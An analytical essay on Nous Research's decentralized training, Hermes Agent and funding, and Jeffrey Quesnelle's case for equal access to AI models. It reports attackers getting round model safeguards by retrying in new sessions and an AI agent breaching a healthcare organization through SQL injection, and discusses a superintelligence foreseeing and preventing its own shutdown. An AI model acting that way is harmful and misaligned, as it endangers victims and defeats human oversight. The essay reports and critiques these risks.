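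Epoch AI did not expect bandwidth to hold these projects back. Methods like DeMo had made much larger runs technically feasible, and hardware was plentiful, since even the largest data center held less than 2% of all AI computing power. The hard part was getting enough hardware into one network. Quesnelle had hoped that the community would start contributing computing power if Nous could solve "that one technical problem". Nous did a lot to solve it, but kept most of the community out while it tested the network.

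### Other companies' models

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but Nous built its main Hermes 4 models on the older Llama 3.1. The later Hermes 4.3, which Nous had planned as another Hermes 4 model, is built on a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

Hermes 4.3 is also the best evidence that Psyche is useful. According to Nous Research's *Introducing Hermes 4.3*, the company fine-tuned the model twice, once in the ordinary way and once on 24 Psyche machines in data centers connected over the internet. The Psyche version did better on a set of tests, and exchanging updates between machines did not slow training down. The two runs used different optimizers, so it is hard to say why the Psyche version did better, but distance clearly did no great harm. However, Nous could already fine-tune models without Psyche. It had meant the network to free it from other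 companies' foundation models, but the first production model trained on the network was still built on one.

The *Nous Blog* describes a programming model that Nous Research built on Alibaba's Qwen3 and a later project that trained another Qwen model "to reinforce Western values", an odd aim for a company that had promised models aligned to the user. Nous has kept working on faster ways to train foundation models, including one that it says cuts the time by a factor of two to three. But its released models still depend on other companies choosing to release theirs. That risk has probably fallen, because Meta is no longer almost the only supplier, and Nous would be cut off only if all of them stopped at once. But Nous has no more control over ByteDance or Alibaba than it had over Meta.

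### Hermes Agent and the business plan

Quesnelle was still arguing for decentralized AI in January 2026, when Raoul Pal the Journey Man's *AI Is Inevitable. But Can It Be Better?* (2026) described him as on a mission to keep nation-states from controlling AI through a few companies. The next month, Nous released Hermes Agent, which soon became its main product. It works on a user's computer or through apps such as Slack and WhatsApp, remembers past projects, and writes reusable instructions, called "skills", for jobs it has done before. Users choose which model runs it.

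Malhotra told Yang that an agent becomes personal through its memory of the user's conversations and the skills the two have built up together, and that the model is interchangeable. He said he barely notices a change in personality when he swaps models, because his agent has so much context about him.

This amounts to a second answer to the Llama 4 question. In 2024 Quesnelle wanted the community to make its own foundation model so that no company could cut it off. With Hermes Agent, a user who loses access to one model can switch to another and keep everything the agent has learned. This is much cheaper than training a model and works today, but it protects users only as long as someone keeps offering a good enough alternative. Malhotra was also talking about personality, and a weaker model with the same memories may have a familiar manner but still fail at the task. If he is right, users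 also have less reason to choose a Hermes model, because context can supply much of the character that Nous used to train into the weights.

*Nous Research raises $90M to bring Hermes AI agent to businesses* (Dina, 2026) reports the company's figure of more than 24 million clones, or copies of Hermes Agent's code, since February. One person or automated system can make many copies, so the number of users is probably much lower. Nous also estimates that the agent accounts for about 2.5% of the tokens that all language models process worldwide. In one demonstration, the company had 1,393 copies of the agent work on its own code for about 19 hours. They cut the main code by about a third, for roughly $19,300 in model fees.

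Investors' interests have changed along with the product. In January 2024 Nous raised $5.2 million in a round led by Distributed Global and OSS Capital, according to CypherHunter's *Nous Research raised $5.2 million in a Seed funding round*. Schwartz said its early rounds totaled about $20 million and reported another $50 million in April 2025, almost all from the crypto investor Paradigm. In July 2026, The Block's *Decentralized AI project Nous Research in talks to raise $75M* named Robot Ventures as the next round's lead investor. By October that round had grown to $90 million, with money from Nvidia, Samsung and Microsoft's venture fund.

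The reported valuations of $1 billion in 2025 and $1.5 billion in 2026 are not directly comparable. The first was a "token valuation", which usually means the total price of all the crypto tokens a project plans to issue, while an ordinary valuation is the price of the company's shares. The $1.5 billion figure comes from The Wall Street Journal, and Nous has not given a valuation itself. Schwartz reported that Nous had not decided whether to pay contributors in its own token or in Solana's. The product list Nous published in August 2026 includes Psyche but no token, and Dina does not mention one either.

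In 2025 Nous planned to spend much of its new money on computing power and research. The $90 million is for Hermes for Businesses, a version of the agent that is supposed to let companies choose models by price and purpose, keep their use of AI private and own the knowledge the agent builds up. Nous will have to compete with much richer companies. Instinct, another maker of personal agents, has raised $1 billion, and Meta launched its own agent in September. Nvidia, now an investor in Nous, has built a business platform on a rival open-source agent.

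## AI risk and who should hold powerful models

Quesnelle had another reason for spreading AI widely, which was that he thought it the safest course. He set out his case in March 2025, in *Jeffrey Quesnelle on Nous Research, large language models, and the human mind*. Nous was not ignoring safety, he said, and equal access was its "safety line". His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Today's AI is matrix multiplication, which is elementary arithmetic. People now know that arithmetic can produce intelligence, so nobody can contain it. The "cat's out of the bag".
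2. Once a model can improve itself, its owner will pull away from everyone else. The first group to get there could dictate terms to the rest of the world, as he thinks the US did when it alone had atomic weapons.
3. That leaves two options. One group can lock the technology down while everyone else hopes the group is on their side, or everyone can have it.
4. Relying on one group's good character is too risky. Its leader may turn out to be a bad person, or may die and leave someone else in charge.
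5. Everyone should therefore have equal access to the same level of AI.

He compared wide access to powerful models with American gun ownership. People have guns and know that others have them, which he thinks gives individuals and small groups some autonomy. He then raised an objection himself, asking whether everyone should have atomic bombs. "I don't know", he said, but he thought bombs were different because they are extremely hard to build and require physical materials that governments can control, whereas nobody can control matrix multiplication.

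That difference concerns whether control is possible, not how dangerous AI is. Quesnelle had just used the atomic bomb to show how much power AI might give its first owner. If AI is anything like that powerful, giving it to everyone is hard to defend unless containment is hopeless, so his argument depends mostly on his claim that AI can't be contained.

### Whether anyone can contain AI

Nobody can control the physics of nuclear fission either, but governments limit the spread of nuclear weapons by controlling uranium, plutonium and the equipment for making them usable. AI also has a physical bottleneck, in chips and data centers. Quesnelle himself named the shortage of GPUs as the main obstacle for open-source developers. He also told Habibian that the next global conflicts would probably involve AI, perhaps through access to chipmaking or rare earth minerals. Countries would be unlikely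 to fight over chips if they could not keep them from one another. Habibian wondered in passing whether GPU clusters might be as controllable as nuclear reactors, but moved on before Quesnelle could answer.

In June 2026 the US government showed how quickly it can restrict a closed model. Late on a Friday, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing undefined national security concerns, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. Anthropic then withdrew Claude Fable 5 and Mythos entirely, according to *The AI cyber wars are hotting up*, an article from the British accountancy body ICAEW.

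Liron Shapira, who favors a pause in AI development, welcomed the order in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*. He called the government's rationale "boneheaded" but thought the precedent mattered far more, because it showed that "we can actually pause AI". That overstates the precedent, since the order restricted access to finished models on one company's servers and did not stop anyone from training new ones.

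Quesnelle's argument is stronger for models that people have already downloaded. Governments could probably still limit who trains the most powerful future models, but running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, and nobody can recall copies that have been released. Something similar happened with CyberStrikeAI, a program for testing a network's defenses. The Hacker News' *ThreatBook Kills Open-Source Version of CyberStrikeAI* (2026) reports that its maker discontinued the open-source version after attackers abused it, but that independent copies remain available. Model weights are just as easy to copy.

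Nous has been trying to make such limits harder to enforce. Quesnelle said he wanted AI that "exists nowhere and therefore can't be shut down or taken away". If companies could train leading models on scattered computers, governments could no longer control AI by watching a few large data centers. To that extent, Quesnelle is helping to bring about the situation he calls unavoidable. That situation is still some way off because training runs over the internet remain far smaller than those for leading models.

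### Pausing and slowing down

In July 2025, Malhotra argued on Wes Roth's AI Pod that a pause was unrealistic. Quesnelle evidently agrees. When people ask him whether to stop AI, he tells them that humanity's "original sin was the written word" and that the time to stop was before anyone invented writing.

A strong argument for this view is that rivals who distrust each other would all have to stop at once and be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic acknowledged the difficulty in June 2026, when it suggested a global mechanism for slowing or even pausing AI development. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* reports that the company cited agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model. Anthropic said the leading labs would all need to take part and have a credible way to show that they were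 complying, but it gave few specifics.

Support for slowing AI development has grown since Malhotra spoke. Fist and Khan report in *Should we pace AI self improvement* that more than 1,300 employees of US frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the government to support tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic posted messages of support. Anthropic's chief executive went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies had to improve their models more slowly.

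Even so, two months later Amodei (2026) still called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. So Malhotra's view of a general pause has held up so far, and a leading advocate of slowing down shares it. But a coordinated slowdown could also gain time, and it looks more plausible now than in July 2025.

### Equal weights and unequal computing power

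Quesnelle's fear of a decisive lead is reasonable, though his example, the atomic bomb, gave the US a less decisive lead than he suggests. The US was the only country with atomic bombs for just four years, and it could not make the Soviet Union leave Eastern Europe in that time. A model that sped up its own development might extend a lead much faster than a bomb could. Anthropic said in June that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company added to its systems, but also that AI was not yet improving itself without people.

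Open weights may not prevent such a lead. If one running copy of a model needs eight data-center GPUs, a company with 80,000 GPUs can run 10,000 copies at once, each testing ideas for a better model. A university with 80 can run 10 copies, and a hobbyist with one gaming card can run none. All three have the same weights, but the company will improve its model far faster.

An Anthropic experiment gives some idea of how much extra computing helps in finding security flaws. *AI's 'middle class' has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) describes how groups of AI agents searched 15 open-source projects. Agents working separately found 21 flaws using about 6.5 million tokens, while a group that shared information found 266 using about 27 million. Coordination presumably accounts for some of the difference, but a user who could not afford the extra tokens could not have run the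 larger search.

Quesnelle recognizes the problem, according to TWiT's article. Psyche was supposed to narrow the gap, but it has not come close.

Unequal access can still be valuable. Albert Ziegler of XBOW, a security company, told Johnson that cheaper models, including some with open weights, had become worth using for hacking tests. Because they cost less, a tester can let them run longer, and they sometimes "come from behind and leapfrog the big frontier model". Six months earlier, he said, they would have got lost in a long task.

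The June order is also a good argument for open weights. Foreign users of Anthropic's newest models lost access because of a dispute they had no part in. Someone with a model on their own computer would have kept it. ICAEW reports that many countries are now looking for ways to develop their own AI. This supports a more modest claim than Quesnelle's, that open models protect people from being cut off even if they do not stop the richest companies from pulling ahead.

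### What attackers do with open models

Attackers have also benefited from cheaper models. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Johnson (2026), in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*, explains that the attackers combine programs made for testing an organization's own defenses with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to closed models.

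Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike said it was tracking dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. With the right software around it, an older open model such as DeepSeek can become a powerful hacking tool. Loui said the safeguards were easy to overcome and that an attacker could start a new session and try again. In an attack on a healthcare organization in Argentina, the attacker named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in, with hardly any other instructions. Within 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a SQL injection flaw, a well-known kind that lets an outsider send commands to a database.

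Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports similar warnings from the US, Switzerland, Italy and Germany. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, says Artex was drawing the most attention, and that the FBI said both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. The NCSC named five other programs, none of which was Hermes Agent.

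Some of this fits what Quesnelle expected. He told Habibian that he was less worried about the short term because AI would be "a magnifier for people's leverage", and society already had ways to deal with people who caused harm. The NCSC said the tools gave typical attackers no new capability, their attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. But Quesnelle also compared malicious uses of AI to crimes that happen "a few times a year", which now looks far too optimistic given that dozens of groups are at work.

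People misuse closed models as well. Otto (2026), in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, lists operations that Anthropic disrupted, including a Russian-aligned spying campaign against more than 20 organizations and a group of Chinese undergraduates who developed ways to exploit software flaws. The important difference is that Anthropic can watch how people use Claude and close their accounts, while the maker of an open model can do neither once someone runs it on their own machine.

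Another problem with the firearms comparison is that it assumes people with the same weapon will deter each other, or at least be able to defend themselves. In September, the NCSC's David Chismon argued that AI would help attackers more than defenders for now. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports his view that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely. This makes sense because an attacker loses little when an agent fails repeatedly, while a defender's agent can do serious damage with a single mistake, such as shutting down the wrong hospital server. Deterrence also depends on knowing who attacked, which is much harder online than in a gunfight.

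Quesnelle could fairly reply that Chismon was describing the near term, and that losing open models would not make defenders safer, because attackers already have copies. This is a good reason to let people keep using today's open models, but a much weaker reason to release every stronger model that follows.

### The dog rule

Quesnelle's main proposal for dealing with misuse is "the dog rule". If your dog bites somebody, you are responsible, and he thinks the same should apply to anyone who gives an AI access to the outside world. People would be careful because "it's your neck on the line". Each user would have a reason to find out what a safe AI looks like, so nobody would have to work it out in advance.

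He prefers this to models that refuse dangerous requests. He compared building such models to raising children to believe they cannot hurt anyone, which would leave them unprepared for the one person who finds out how. Children instead learn that violence is possible, why it is wrong and what happens to people who commit it.

The rule works only if a court can find the person responsible and that person can pay. Let *p* be the chance that the victim finds the user and wins, *H* the cost of the harm and *A* what the user owns. A user who thinks only about money expects to lose *p* × min(*H*, *A*). For $10 million of harm, a hospital group with ample assets and a 90% chance of losing in court would expect to pay $9 million, while an anonymous hacker with $50,000 and a 10% chance of losing would expect to pay $5,000.

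AI may be making *p* smaller. Analysts told Johnson that hackers increasingly build new software for each attack, which makes it harder to identify them by their tools. Nobody could pay for the damage from a large enough disaster.

The dog rule is more promising for ordinary businesses, which are easy to find and usually have assets. A government could also require insurance, as it does for cars. The police would still deal with criminals. The rule would then be a sensible part of a legal system, but it would not be enough to justify giving everyone the most powerful models.

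Amodei takes much the same view of liability. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage in which he wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause through a lack of reasonable care, but rejects the idea that liability alone can ensure safety. Mowshowitz agrees, because he thinks the incentives are misaligned. Quesnelle's version is stricter for users, who would be liable for everything their AI did, even if they had been careful. But it barely addresses companies that publish a model and leave others to run it, as Nous does.

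### Who gets to call AI dangerous

Quesnelle was scathing about lab leaders who warn about AI while building it, citing "the Anthropic CEO" (Amodei) as an example. He summarized their position as saying that AI is so dangerous that "we're the only ones who can be trusted" to work on it, and said this always seemed to work out in the companies' favor. He would be more inclined to believe them if they offered to hand AI over to the government, stop working on it and let their shares go to zero.

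Karpf (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, which points out that Amodei called for a slowdown while Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public. But Karpf concludes that the industry should not police itself, which supports outside regulation rather than giving everyone the same models.

Amodei's November essay is a partial answer. He announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. The law would also limit how quickly AI could take over its own development and let the government block risky training. Anthropic would then no longer be the only judge of its own safety, which answers Quesnelle's objection that nobody should design such an important system around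 one person's character.

It fails the test he set. Anthropic would go on building AI and its owners would keep their shares. The delay is short and voluntary, and smaller-scale research continues. On the possibility that safe AI proves impossible, Amodei says "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop", but that leaves the decision with Anthropic. Mowshowitz adds that by racing to stay ahead, the company pushes others to race too.

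The test is also rather unfair. A person can think a technology is dangerous and still believe that careful companies should build it under supervision, just as people who worry about plane crashes may work for airlines. A speaker's financial interest does not make a warning false, and Nous has its own interest in the conclusion that everyone should have open models.

Amodei's proposal also weakens Quesnelle's framing of the choice as one between one trusted group and everyone, because several companies could compete under a government that answers to voters. Quesnelle might reply that a few companies and a government are still a very small group, and that the June order shows how abruptly a government can use such power. That danger is real, but it calls for courts and legislatures that can overrule officials, which equal access to weights would not provide.

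### Superintelligence

Quesnelle was much less sure about superintelligence, an AI better than people at everything, and told Habibian he was "still undecided". But he did not consider it a remote possibility. He warned that every claim about what AI could not do had "fallen mercilessly" over the previous five years, and thought it very likely that models would surpass the best humans at reasoning about code within two or three years.

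He took seriously the problem of switching such a system off, because if it is smarter than any human, it will have foreseen the attempt and taken steps to prevent it. Building one that won't try to take over is also hard, because its makers may phrase its goal slightly wrong, like a careless wish to a genie. He thought people who expected to work out all the equations in advance were repeating the top-down thinking he disliked in lab leaders.

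Equal access does little about this danger and could make it worse. If each group that builds a superintelligence has an independent 1% chance of losing control of it, the chance that at least one group does so is about 5% with five groups and about 63% with a hundred. These numbers are only an illustration. Many AIs might keep each other in check, but only if the well-behaved ones were strong enough to stop the others, and Quesnelle did not try to show that they would be.

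His confidence came partly from his religion. He said that as a devout Catholic he believed everything would ultimately be all right, and that he would worry more if he saw the world in purely materialist terms. He also reads the line in Genesis about God making man in his image as a statement about humanity's relationship with God rather than its intelligence, so he does not think people lose their worth when machines become more intelligent than they are. His faith explains why he can work on AI without much fear, but it gives people who do not share it no reason to expect a good outcome.

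Quesnelle anticipated that some would call it hypocritical to worry about the long term while still building AI. He answered that the technology already exists and that all anyone can do is try to make the world better in the time they have. Amodei made a similar defense in his September essay, where he wrote that holding back would deprive people of AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian powers.
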